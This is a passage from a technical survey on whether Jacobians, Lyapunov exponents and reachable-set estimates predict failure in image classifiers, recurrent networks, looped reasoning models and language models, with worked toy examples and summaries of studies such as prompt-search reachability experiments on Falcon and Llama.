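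If every entry of the matrix is zero or positive, no terms can cancel, and the box is the smallest one that contains the true set. This holds for the example matrix with the 4, even though that matrix temporarily amplifies changes and the rotating matrix never does. Xie and Alanwar also construct a small LSTM, a common kind of recurrent network, in which disturbances die out but the box ends up at least 0.94 wide, however small the disturbances are. The width of an interval bound can therefore reflect the signs of the weights and the number of steps more than any danger of failure.

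*Zonotopes* reduce the problem by keeping track of shared causes. A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own variable between −1 and 1. A linear layer maps one zonotope exactly to another. The method replaces each nonlinear function with its best straight-line approximation and adds a new variable for the error. The number of variables grows with every layer, so in practice one sets a limit and merges the excess. Xie and Alanwar tested both kinds of bounds on a disturbance to one token in a trained GRU, another recurrent network. They found that the interval bounds became useless after a few dozen tokens. The zonotope bounds stayed informative for longer as the limit on variables rose, eventually for at least 1,024 tokens.

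### Sampling and value functions

Sampling, by contrast, can underestimate the reachable set. Researchers run the system many times with random inputs and record the states it ends up in. Every recorded state is reachable, but the sample may miss rare ones. If each input to the one-number network is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, only about one run in 30,000 flips the answer within three steps, because all three inputs have to be close to −1. A sample of 10,000 runs would contain no flips about 70% of the time.

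Statistical guarantees for sampling therefore leave out a small share of the runs. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, adapt a result by Alex Devonport and Murat Arcak for the smallest box around $m$ sampled outputs. With confidence $1-\delta$, the box contains at least a share $1-\epsilon$ of all outputs if

$$m \ge \frac{2n}{\epsilon}\log\frac{2n}{\delta},$$

where $n$ is the number of values in each output. With $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.05, a single value needs 148 runs, and a vector of 4,096 needs about two million. Even then, the 5% of outputs that the box may omit could include all the failures.

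Backward tubes call for a *value function*. Let $\ell(h)$ be the distance from state $h$ to the failure region, counted as negative inside it. Then define $V_0(h) = \ell(h)$ and

$$V_{t+1}(h) = \min\Big\{\ell(h),\ \min_{x \in U} V_t(F(h,x))\Big\}.$$

$V_t(h)$ is the smallest distance that the worst allowed inputs can produce within $t$ steps, and the tube contains the states where $V_t(h)$ is zero or negative. In the one-number network, with inputs between −1 and 1, $V_3$ is −0.16 at the settled state. Bansal and colleagues explain that the standard method solves the continuous-time version on a grid of states, which becomes unworkable as the number of dimensions grows. With 100 grid points per dimension, a six-dimensional grid needs a trillion points.

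For larger systems, researchers train a neural network to approximate the value function, as Karnik and Bansal do for language models. This makes high-dimensional states manageable, but the estimated set is no longer guaranteed to be correct. Where the value function is near zero, a small error can put a state on the wrong side of the boundary, and the error is hard to bound for states unlike those in the training data.

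### What short prompts can make a language model write

In 2023, Bhargava and colleagues studied the reachable set of language models by proving that some outputs are impossible and searching for prompts that produce others.

The proof concerns a single self-attention layer, in which each token's output is a weighted average of vectors computed from all the tokens. Some of the tokens are fixed text, and $k$ tokens are a prompt that someone is free to choose. A desired output is unreachable if, for any fixed token $i$,

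$$\|y_i^{\perp}\| > k\,\frac{e^{\alpha}\,\sigma_v M_u}{g_i}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sigma_q \sigma_k M_u M_x}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

$y_i^{\perp}$ is the component of the fixed text's output that is perpendicular to the desired output when there is no prompt. The prompt would have to cancel this component. $\sigma_q$, $\sigma_k$ and $\sigma_v$ are the largest singular values of the layer's query, key and value matrices, and $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors. $M_u$ and $M_x$ are the largest norms of the prompt vectors and the fixed-text vectors, and $g_i$ is the total weight that token $i$ gives the fixed text before normalisation. Larger singular values and longer prompts give the prompt more influence, so the proof excludes fewer outputs.

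The bound assumes that every vector points in the most amplified direction. It becomes loose when a few singular values are much larger than the others, and the exponential $e^\alpha$, which is about 22,000 when $\alpha$ is 10, magnifies the error. An output that passes the test may still be unreachable. The proof covers only one attention layer of a transformer.

Bhargava and colleagues took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and searched for a prompt of at most ten tokens that, placed before the passage, would make a chosen token the model's most likely continuation. They built prompts of up to three tokens one token at a time. For longer prompts, they used gradients to pick promising token replacements.

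| Target token | Model | Passage–target pairs | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual next token | Falcon-7b | 5,000 | 97.2% |
| The actual next token | Llama-7b | 5,000 | 98.6% |
| The actual next token | Falcon-40b | 500 | 97.0% |
| One of the model's 75 most likely tokens | Falcon-7b | 1,875 | 89.4% |
| One of the model's 75 most likely tokens | Llama-7b | 1,875 | 85.5% |
| One of the model's 75 most likely tokens | Falcon-40b | 750 | 85.7% |
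| Any token, chosen uniformly | Falcon-7b | 616 | 46.4% |

These figures are lower limits, since a failed search does not prove that no working prompt exists. The last row comes closest to measuring the set's size. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so short prompts can produce at least about 30,000 different next tokens for an average passage. Prompts of four tokens or fewer were enough to produce a few of the least likely tokens.

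The 97% measures how often a search found a prompt that produced the correct token, not the model's accuracy. The search had the correct token as its target and tried thousands of prompts, whereas an ordinary user writes one prompt without knowing the answer. For most passages, the reachable set contains the right continuation along with thousands of wrong ones, whether or not the model would have answered correctly by itself. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often or why the model goes wrong without a well-chosen prompt.

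### Controllable sets with statistical guarantees

Cheng and colleagues used ordinary requests instead of searching for unusual prompts. For example, they asked models for text with a given degree of formality, scored the reply with a separate classifier, and told the model whether it had been too formal or too informal. A dialogue could last five turns. Their reachable set contains the scores that such dialogues produce from one opening text. Their *controllable set* contains the scores that dialogues can produce from at least 90% of opening texts.

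The method treats the model as a black box. It assumes only that the scores are bounded and that the researcher draws the requests and the opening texts independently from fixed distributions. It divides the scores into $N$ bins and ignores any bin that a dialogue lands in with a probability below $p$. To find all the others with confidence $1-\delta$, it needs

$$m \ge \max\left(N,\ \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

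dialogues. For ten bins and $p = \delta = 0.05$, this is 104. Cheng and colleagues checked the formula by estimating one model's true distribution from 10,000 replies and repeating the procedure 200 times. The 104 samples met the 95% target, and about 40 would have been enough.

A second formula gives the number of opening texts. At the study's settings, the two formulas together require roughly 60 opening texts with 200 dialogues each, or about 12,500 dialogues. The estimated controllable set is the overlap of all the reachable sets, and the theorem limits how much the overlap wrongly includes. The paper also wrongly claims that the overlap never leaves out a score that belongs in the controllable set. Suppose a score is reachable from 95% of opening texts and never occurs from the rest. It meets the 90% definition, but it would appear in all 60 reachable sets less than 5% of the time. The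 study's findings that a model is controllable are therefore better supported than its findings that a model is not.

None of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters covered the full range of formality when the request contained no examples. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered it by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. The ranking changed when the request was for a sentence with a given average word length. Gemma3-4B covered 61% of that range, SmolLM3-3B 18% and Qwen3-4B 7%. Coverage of formality rose with size among Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Without examples, even the largest missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, where random scores would miss by 0.33.

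Coverage can fail to predict success at the task. Two image generators, FLUX-s and SDXL, covered the whole range of colour saturation, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. Conversely, SmolLM3-3B usually gave an even or odd number as requested, but failed the test of controllability because its behaviour varied with the opening text. Both language-model studies count outputs rather than internal states, and neither compares the reachable sets of failed and successful attempts.

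## Why might a local measure foretell failure, and why might it not?

Jacobians and reachable sets describe how a system responds to change, while failure depends on whether its answer is right. One argument connecting these measures to failure concerns disturbances that push the state across the boundary between two answers, and another concerns how the state itself moves as the computation continues. Both arguments are mathematically sound, but neither refers to the correct answer, so neither can show on its own whether the system will fail.

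### How a disturbance changes an answer

Suppose a system takes one more step and then reads its answer from the resulting state. The *decision margin* is how far that state can move before the answer changes. If the present state contains a disturbance of size $e$, the step amplifies it by at most the Jacobian's largest singular value, $\sigma$. To first order, the disturbance can therefore change the answer only if

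$$\sigma e \ge \text{margin}.$$

For the matrix with rows (0.5, 4) and (0, 0.5), $\sigma$ is 4.06. With a margin of 0.5, a disturbance must have a size of at least 0.5/4.06, or about 0.12, to change the answer. In a system that amplifies nothing ($\sigma = 1$), it must be at least 0.5. Disturbances between 0.12 and 0.5 can therefore change the answer of the amplifying system but not of the other.

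The answer may stay the same even when the condition is met. A disturbance of 0.2 moves the state by 0.81 if it lies in the most stretched direction, but if it affects only the first number, it shrinks to 0.1 and the answer does not change.

*Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) gives a sharper version for classifiers, which choose the class with the highest score. If $z_k(x)$ is the score of class $k$ for input $x$ and $c$ is the correct class, the smallest change to the input that produces an error is approximately

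$$d^* = \min_{k \ne c} \frac{|z_c(x) - z_k(x)|}{\|\nabla z_c(x) - \nabla z_k(x)\|}.$$

The numerator is the gap between two scores, and the denominator is how fast that gap can change. A disturbance that raises both scores equally has no effect on the gap.

This formula is the best reason to expect a Jacobian to provide information that output confidence does not. *Noisy Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) points out that a large score gap does not imply that the input is far from the boundary. A gap of 2 that can change at a rate of 40 can disappear after a move of 0.05, while a gap of 0.5 that changes at a rate of 1 survives any move shorter than 0.5. A move one-tenth as long can therefore change the more confident classifier's answer.

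### When an answer can no longer change

A looped model's state keeps moving even when nothing disturbs it, so a right answer can be lost simply because the loop runs on. Viakhirev and colleagues prove a condition under which this cannot happen. Let $\delta_t$ be the distance the state moves in step $t$, and let the remaining path be the total of all the moves still to come:

$$R_t = \delta_t + \delta_{t+1} + \delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

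If the remaining path is shorter than the decision margin at step $t$, the answer is the same at every later step.

The proof uses only the fact that the distance between two states is at most the length of the path between them. Every later state therefore lies within $R_t$ of the present one, and every state that close gives the same answer, by the definition of the margin. The proof makes no first-order approximation, so the result holds for large moves as well as small ones.

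Small steps alone don't guarantee that the answer will stay the same. If the state moves 0.01 per step straight towards a boundary 0.5 away, the answer stays the same for about 50 steps and then flips. Even steps that shrink towards zero can add up to an infinite distance, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... does. In such cases, the answer could still change however long it has stayed the same.

Near a fixed point, the ratio of each step's length to the previous one's is roughly the spectral radius of the Jacobian. If this ratio is 0.8, the remaining path is five times the current step. With a margin of 0.5, the answer is safe once the steps are shorter than 0.1, which takes 11 steps if the initial one has length 1. If the ratio is 0.95, it takes 72 steps. A non-normal system may take longer because its steps can grow before they shrink.

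In practice, one has to extrapolate the remaining path from the steps so far, and the margin is hard to measure when several nonlinear layers turn the state into an answer. But the proposition links a measure of dynamics to a specific failure, losing a correct answer through further computation.

### Stable and wrong

A model's internal state may settle on a wrong answer. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, studied a looped model called HRM, which solved 55% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles. They projected the path of its state onto a plane and found two kinds of failure. The state either wandered or oscillated without settling, or converged to a fixed point that decoded to a wrong grid. A monitor that flags only unsettled states would detect the first kind of failure but classify the second as a success.

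For one puzzle, Ren and Liu also started the model from many different states. It reached the solution in one or two passes through the loop when it started near the correct fixed point. When it started near the wrong one, it moved to that point and stayed there for many passes or for good. Both points attract nearby states, so stability does not distinguish them. The wrong grid appears to be a local minimum in the number of broken Sudoku rules. The number rises slightly on the way from there to the solution before it falls to zero. Ren and Liu classified the paths by eye, so their examples show that both kinds of failure exist but not how common each is.

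Language models' outputs can also be consistent but wrong. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) asked a model and a compressed version of it to name the largest planet. The original gave Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn on different tries, while the compressed version named the sun six times. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), three language models selected genes from statistical results. Their answers were nearly identical from run to run, yet some shared no genes with the reference. Neither study measured a Jacobian, but both show that repeatability is poor evidence of correctness.

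A more defensible claim is that a correct answer is more likely to survive a change of wording, context or language if its internal representations are more stable. *Do correct answers have stable latent knowledge support?* (2026) proposes this, but it also found that stability did not consistently improve with correctness across models.

### Why a correct system has to be sensitive

Perfect stability is easy to achieve, but it can make a model useless. Labovich (2026) notes in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* that if a loop receives the problem only as its starting state, and each step shrinks the distances between all states, it always converges to the same output, whatever the problem. To be useful, a model needs fixed points that vary with the problem.

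The one-number network from the opening section uses both sensitivity and stability to do its task, which is to store the sign of its first input and ignore later ones. It doubles small changes near 0, so the first input can push the state to one side, and shrinks them about sixfold near 0.96, which protects the answer. Replacing the 2 in its update map with 0.5 makes it shrink small changes everywhere. An input of 1 then moves the state to 0.76, but without further input the state decays to 0.36, 0.18 and 0.09, and is below 0.001 after ten steps. A stray input of −0.001 is then enough to flip the answer. The modified network is much worse at the task, even though its Jacobian never exceeds 0.5, while the original's reaches 2.

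For some tasks, low sensitivity makes success impossible. The parity task is to decide whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, so flipping any bit changes the answer. Average sensitivity is the number of bits whose flip changes the answer, averaged over all strings. For strings of 101 bits, it is 101 for parity but only about 8 for a majority vote. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that the average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer grows only about as fast as the square root of the string's length, apart from logarithmic factors. A one-layer transformer therefore can't compute parity for long strings. Two layers are enough in principle, but *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) explains that parity is very hard for transformers to learn. Flipping a bit is a much larger change than the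 infinitesimal ones a Jacobian describes, but these results still show that a system can fail because it responds too little to changes in its input.

Image classifiers can fail this way too. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues found in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) that networks reacted too much to irrelevant changes and too little to relevant ones. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) that fixing one problem can worsen the other. They turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, and overly stable classifiers still labelled it 3. They also tested a classifier mathematically guaranteed to be 87% accurate under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. When images were altered within that limit so that people saw a different digit, the classifier agreed with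 people on 60% of the images altered by an algorithm and 12% of those altered by people. Under the guarantee, the original label counted as correct even after the digit had changed.

### Small derivatives and distant jumps

A Jacobian can also give a badly wrong estimate of how large a disturbance a system can withstand. At the one-number network's settled state, the derivative of the next state with respect to the input is 0.083. The state is 0.96 from the boundary, so the first-order estimate of the input needed to flip the answer is −11.5. The true figure is −1.92. The estimate is six times too large because the network becomes far more sensitive as it approaches the boundary.

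*Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (2016) avoids this error by dividing the margin by the largest Jacobian in the neighbourhood. The derivative with respect to the input is never more than 1, so no input smaller than 0.96 can flip the answer. The smallest input that does flip it is twice that size. In a large network, finding the largest Jacobian is also much harder than measuring the Jacobian at one state.

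Transformers also seem to have stable regions separated by boundaries. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) moved gradually from one prompt's internal vector to another's and recorded the model's output along the way. The output barely changed over long stretches, then changed abruptly. The boundaries were sharper in larger models and after more training, and randomly initialised models had none. A small Jacobian in such a model indicates that the state is not on a boundary, but not how far away the nearest one is.

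Physicists met this problem earlier. *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm* (Menck, Heitzig and colleagues, 2013) describes a forest that regrows only while its cover stays above a threshold. Cover $C$ grows at the rate $r(1-C)C$ while above the threshold, and dies at the rate $xC$. With $r = 1$ and $x = 0.2$, cover settles at 0.8, and the forest recovers from small losses at a rate of 0.8 per unit of time. If the threshold is 0.2, the forest can survive a loss of almost 0.6. If drought raises the threshold to 0.7, a loss of slightly more than 0.1 destroys the forest, although the local rate of recovery is still 0.8. Local and global stability can also move in opposite directions. *Local versus global stability in dynamical systems with consecutive Hopf-Bifurcations* (2023) constructs systems whose *basin of attraction*, the set of states that return to the stable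 one, is largest exactly where local stability disappears.

### Direction against size

Amplification is harmless if it never reaches the answer. For instance, if a system with the example matrix reads its answer from the second number, the fourfold growth in the first doesn't affect the answer.

Most directions in a language model's state have little effect on any one choice. For a multiple-choice question with four options, *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026) calculates that at most four of the final state's thousands of dimensions affect which option the model picks. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that 86% to 94% of a random change at the layers it studied falls in directions that have no effect on the output.

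A direction that has no effect on the output now may matter a step later. Suppose a system's state includes two numbers, and the system reads its answer from the first. Changing the second by 0.2 has no immediate effect, but one step later that change has moved the first by 0.8, enough to cross a margin of 0.5. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) likewise warns that in transformers, a direction can contribute to the model's internal computation while having almost no effect on the output. A researcher therefore has to follow a change through to the answer before calling it harmless.

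The same holds for reachable sets. Suppose two systems would each be in state (1, 0) after one step if undisturbed, and each fails if the first number is negative. Disturbances of size up to 1 occur before the step.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Factor applied to a change in the first number | 2 | 0.5 |
| Factor applied to a change in the second number | 0.5 | 2 |
| Area of the reachable set | 3.14 | 3.14 |
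| Longest half-axis | 2 | 2 |
| Range of the first number | −1 to 3 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Can it fail? | Yes | No |

The two Jacobians have the same singular values, eigenvalues and departure from normality, so no score computed only from those numbers can tell the systems apart. A larger set may even be safer. Factors of 0.9 and 10 make the area nine times as large, but the first number never falls below 0.1. Telling which system can fail requires comparing how far each system can move toward failure with its margin in that direction.

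Size is also ambiguous because a language model needs a large set of possible outputs across all prompts to answer different questions, but a large set may also mean that an irrelevant phrase can change its answer to the same question. A small set may mean that the system is reliable or that it cannot express the right answer. Size is informative only when the researcher keeps the task fixed and varies details that should not affect the answer.

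There is still a case for measuring the size of the basin. Lundström (2017), in *How to find simple nonlocal stability and resilience measures*, describes a ball that is easy to knock off a wide stand because it sits near one edge. To capture this kind of weakness, *Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems* (2015) looks for the weakest push that dislodges a system. Menck and colleagues prefer the basin's volume because no one can identify the single most relevant direction in a system with many variables. Which measure is better depends on the disturbances. An attacker will look for the weakest push, but random noise in thousands of dimensions rarely points in that direction, so for noise the share of disturbances that the system survives may be the better guide.

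### Three hypotheses

These objections show only that systems with stable errors or harmless amplification can exist. Training may rarely produce such systems, so a local measure could still correlate usefully with failure. Three hypotheses about trained systems are worth testing.

*One general scalar predicts failure across systems.* Training rewards right answers, so it may surround them with large, strongly attracting regions and leave most errors where the state settles slowly or not at all. A single score, with its formula, scale and risky direction fixed in advance, would then rank failures as riskier than successes in small networks, looped models, language models and robots. If this hypothesis is right, failures should not be reliably more stable than successes in any class of systems. Systems with the same score should also not differ greatly in failure rate, so a pair of trained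 networks like A and B would count against the hypothesis.

*Particular measures predict particular failure modes in particular architectures.* A positive Lyapunov exponent might predict that a looped model will lose a correct answer but be useless for predicting that a language model will give a wrong date. *HalluGuard* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory with this kind of division, in which a product of Jacobians bounds reasoning errors but not errors from faulty training data. If this hypothesis is right, a measure should not work equally well on failures that its mechanism cannot produce, since that would suggest it detects something more general, such as difficulty. Changing the measure in an experiment should also change how often the matching failure occurs. Researchers have to name the pairs beforehand, because 12 measures and five failure modes make 60 pairs, and about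 three will pass a 5% significance test by chance.

*Apparent prediction mostly reflects difficulty or confidence.* The two arguments for a link give this hypothesis some support. A harder problem often leaves a smaller margin, which delays the step after which the answer is guaranteed not to change. Slow settling would then accompany failure even if it didn't cause it. The numerator of the ratio of score gap to sensitivity is also a measure of confidence, so if sensitivity varies little between attempts, the ratio ranks them almost exactly as confidence does. High AUROCs over many different tasks are therefore not evidence against the hypothesis. An AUROC clearly above 0.5 would contradict it if the attempts compared were by one system at one task and had the same output confidence.

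A measure of sensitivity can capture more than difficulty. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) trained a probe to identify groups of physics problems on which a language model is sensitive to shortcuts. The probe's AUROC was 0.760, and it was still 0.738 after the researchers removed the part of the probe's score that the model's correctness could explain. But the probe compared different problems and predicted sensitivity, not failure, so the result doesn't show whether a measure of dynamics can pick out the failed attempts at a single problem.

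## Do the measures predict failure in small networks that can be measured in full?

Among small networks, measures of dynamics often separate the better from the worse, but which measure works, and even whether a high or low value signals risk, depends on the task. Researchers can compute every Jacobian and Lyapunov exponent in a small network, locate its fixed points, and train hundreds of copies on one task to see which fail, so any link between dynamics and failure should be easiest to find here. Most of the main studies date from 2018 to 2024, and newer studies mainly extend their findings about recurrent networks.

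### Image classifiers

A feed-forward classifier carries no state from one image to the next, so we can treat the whole network as a single step and take the Jacobian of its output with respect to its input. For ten classes and colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, this Jacobian has only 30,720 entries. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, measured it in thousands of fully connected networks. They differentiated the class probabilities and measured the Jacobian's size by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This norm reflects the average effect of a small random change to the image, whereas the largest singular value reflects the worst case.

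One comparison covered 2,160 networks that differed in width, depth, optimiser and other settings but all classified their training images perfectly. Networks with a larger average Jacobian norm on the test images tended to make more errors on new images. This correlation held on every dataset in the study. Four choices that improve accuracy on new images, such as adding shifted copies of the training images, also lowered the norm. But these experiments changed the training, not the Jacobian alone, so they don't show that a lower norm causes better accuracy.

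That is good evidence for a claim about models. The evidence about tasks, which here means individual images, is weaker. Images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than correctly classified ones. The formula for two classes shows why. If $p$ is the probability of one class and $g$ is the gap between the two raw scores, then

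$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,\nabla g.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the classifier gives its answer a probability of 50%, about 0.01 at 99%, and about 0.0001 at 99.99%. The norm therefore tends to be tiny for any confident answer, right or wrong. Novak and colleagues found that the Jacobian of the raw scores, which lacks this factor, predicted test performance less well, so some of the norm's predictive power probably comes from the factor. To show that sensitivity has predictive power beyond that of confidence, one would have to compare images on which the classifier is equally confident.

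*Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) extended the finding to convolutional networks and reported that sensitivity predicts test loss even before training. At that point, sensitivity can only reflect the architecture and the starting weights, so it may help someone choose an architecture but is of little use for predicting which images the trained network will get wrong.

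### Lyapunov exponents and accuracy

A recurrent network has to carry information forward, and its exponents limit how long it can do so. If the largest exponent is −0.1 per step, a small difference shrinks to about 0.00005 of its size in 100 steps. At −0.01, more than a third of the difference remains. Training depends on the same Jacobians, because the error signal travels backwards through them.

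*On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* used this reasoning to choose a measure for each of two tasks. It hypothesized that the largest exponent would matter most for predicting the next character of *War and Peace*, since one slowly fading direction might be enough, and that the overall shape of the spectrum would matter more for motion-capture data with 20 dimensions. The results agreed with both hypotheses. Among 60 text networks, those whose largest exponent was closer to zero had lower loss. Among 30 motion-capture networks, those with a higher mean exponent had lower loss. The samples are small, but the results are more convincing because each measure was chosen to suit its task, rather than picked as the best of many.

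Vogt, Zheng and Shlizerman (2022), in *Lyapunov-Guided Representation of Recurrent Neural Network Performance*, ran a much larger test. They trained 1,200 networks to produce a signal made of four sine waves, 1,200 LSTMs of different sizes to predict characters, and 1,600 networks of eight architectures to recognise handwritten digits presented row by row. They divided the networks into accurate and inaccurate ones, then tried to tell the two groups apart from their Lyapunov exponents.

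The classifiers' score, F1, combines precision (the share of networks labelled accurate that are accurate) with recall (the share of accurate networks that get the label). On the text and digit tasks, half the networks counted as accurate, and the classifiers labelled about half as accurate because they split their scores at the median. F1 is therefore roughly the share of networks labelled correctly, and guessing gets about 0.5.

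| Task | Largest exponent | Mean exponent | Trained embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine-wave signal | 0.504 | 0.705 | 0.724 |
| Next character | 0.859 | 0.834 | 0.877 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.566 | 0.609 | 0.859 |

The largest exponent is a good predictor for text but hardly predicts at all for the other two tasks. The embedding in the last column comes from a small network that Vogt and colleagues trained to compress the full list of exponents and predict each network's loss. This small network is in effect a probe with exponents as its input.

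A good deal of its success on digits may come from recognising the architecture from the exponents, since none of the plain recurrent networks reached the accurate half. The paper's tables include no baseline that uses only the architecture. Even among similar designs, exponents don't always predict performance. Four of the architectures had nearly identical spectra, with many exponents close to zero, but one of the four had a loss about ten times that of the others.

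The study also tested whether the embedding could predict early on which networks would end up accurate. Before any training on digits, it identified 94% of them, with a precision of 77%. After a tenth of the training, it identified 92%, with a precision of 87%. A classifier based on the loss at that point had a recall of only 17%, though its precision was 95%. The study seems to have applied the loss threshold for finished networks, which few partly trained networks could meet. A threshold suited to each stage of training would have made the comparison fairer. By the halfway point, both methods had an F1 of 0.86. The mean exponent had an F1 of 0.71 before training, but this came from labelling roughly nine in ten networks accurate.

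In all these results, "failure" means only that a model's loss is above some cut-off. None of them shows which characters or digits a given network will get wrong.

### Networks that differ only outside their training

Two networks can do equally well in training and fail differently when conditions change. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, first demonstrated this with two neurons. The state follows

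$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -h + W\tanh(h), \qquad h(0) = (1, 0),$$

and the task is to be at (0, 1) at time 10. They trained 10,000 such networks from random starting weights and found several kinds of solution. Some networks have a stable fixed point near the target. Others circle through its neighbourhood indefinitely, and others amplify the state for a while, so that it passes through the target and then decays to zero. The loss at time 10 barely distinguishes them, but at time 30 only a network with a fixed point near the target can be relied on to be close to it. In this case, the long-run dynamics provide information about failure that training performance lacks.

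They then trained 400 networks of 20 to 50 units on each of three harder tasks. In one, the network receives two pulses 20 to 50 steps apart and must produce a third pulse after the same interval. Some networks solve it with a countdown. The first pulse starts the network's state along a path that ends in the output pulse, and the second pulse moves it back to an earlier point on that path. If the gap is much longer than 50 steps, the state reaches the end of the path and the network responds before the second pulse arrives. Other networks enter a *limit cycle*, a closed loop that the state repeats, and behave differently when the gap is too long.

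Four types of solution accounted for 93% of the 400 networks. A classifier that used only activity from the training range, including the speed and curvature of the state's path, predicted the type better than chance. It often confused two types that differ only after the output pulse. Each type responds differently to long gaps, so this result supports the hypothesis that particular measures predict particular failure modes. However, the finding applies only to models, and the classifier predicted types of solution, not error rates.

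In a further task, the networks had to add up one stream of inputs and ignore another, and all of them solved it in roughly the same way. Turner and colleagues linearised each network around a fixed point and recorded five properties, including the second-largest eigenvalue. They found no significant correlations between these properties and the networks' errors on five unusual input patterns. When networks share the same broad solution, these local measures apparently don't predict which of them will do worst on unusual inputs.

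Later work has confirmed that one task can have many solutions. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) found several internal mechanisms among networks trained on the same task with the same loss. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) produced unusual solutions by penalising each new network if its activity could be linearly predicted from that of earlier ones. These networks kept information in constantly changing activity instead of at fixed points. They sometimes did better than ordinary networks in difficult conditions outside their training, so the absence of a stable fixed point is not a reliable sign of fragility.

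Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, asked what makes such differences larger or smaller. They trained 3,400 networks on four tasks, in groups of 50 that differed only in their starting weights. They compared the dynamics of two networks by fitting a linear map to each one's activity, rotating one map to match the other as closely as possible, and measuring the difference that remained. To compare behaviour, they doubled the length of the trial or the memory delay and computed the standard deviation of the errors within each group.

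| Change | Differences in dynamics | Differences in errors on longer trials |
|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Smaller | Smaller |
| Larger network | Smaller | Smaller |
| Penalty for complex or dense weights | Smaller | Smaller |
| Stronger feature learning | Smaller | Larger |

Feature learning is the extent to which training reshapes a network's internal features instead of relying on the random ones it started with. Strengthening it made the networks' dynamics more alike but their errors on longer trials more varied. The average error also rose on three of the tasks, which Huang and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Larger errors usually vary more, so the rise may explain part of the greater spread. Even so, similar dynamics in training don't guarantee similar behaviour outside it. Because the study compares whole groups, it also doesn't show whether the network with the most unusual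 dynamics in a group makes the most unusual errors. The same problem applies to looped reasoning models and to recurrent language models on long inputs, since both may run for more steps than they did in training.

### Damaging the dynamics on purpose

*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) tests causation by damaging networks and observing which tasks fail. Each network learned 15 tasks from neuroscience. In one, the network sees a direction, remembers it, and reports it after a signal. In another, it must report the opposite direction. The networks reuse arrangements of fixed points, called *dynamical motifs*, across tasks that need the same operation. For example, a ring of fixed points stores the remembered direction. When the signal comes, the ring rotates into directions of the state space that affect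 the output.

Units that were active in similar parts of the tasks formed clusters, and Driscoll and colleagues silenced clusters in six example experiments on one network. Silencing a cluster linked to delayed responses impaired only tasks with a delayed response. This barely moved the fixed points while the network was receiving the direction, but at the response stage the ring no longer rotated far enough to produce the right output. Silencing a cluster linked to opposite responses barely affected tasks that didn't require them.

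This is the best causal evidence from small networks that damage to particular dynamics makes particular tasks fail. The result is partly expected, because the researchers chose clusters that were especially active in certain tasks, and silencing the units a task uses usually impairs it. The more informative result is that the fixed points changed mainly at the stage where the task failed. But the experiment didn't isolate the effect of changing a Jacobian, and an undamaged network may fail for other reasons.

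A second experiment came closer to prediction. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on 14 of the tasks, then let them learn the remaining one by changing only the input that indicates which task to do. Three tasks contained a stage whose pattern of activity resembled no stage of any other task, so they should have been hard to learn from existing motifs. Networks did perform worse on two of them than with full training, but the third was easy either way. With only three such tasks, this is modest evidence that activity patterns can predict which tasks a network will fail to learn. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* has since adopted the 15 tasks for testing models of neural activity.

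### When the task is to reproduce dynamics

The link is much closer for learned simulators. These networks learn to predict the next state of a physical system, then take their own predictions as input. For a chaotic system, even a good simulator soon departs from the system's exact path, so researchers judge it by whether it reproduces the system's *attractor* (the set of states the system settles into), Lyapunov exponents and long-run averages.

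Hart (2024), in *Attractor reconstruction with reservoir computers*, studied simulators built on a reservoir, a recurrent network whose random weights stay fixed while training adjusts only the output layer. A reservoir's *conditional Lyapunov exponents* measure how quickly two copies of it converge if they receive the same input but start in different states. Hart found that the simulator reproduces a system accurately only if the largest of these exponents is significantly more negative than the system's own most negative Lyapunov exponent.

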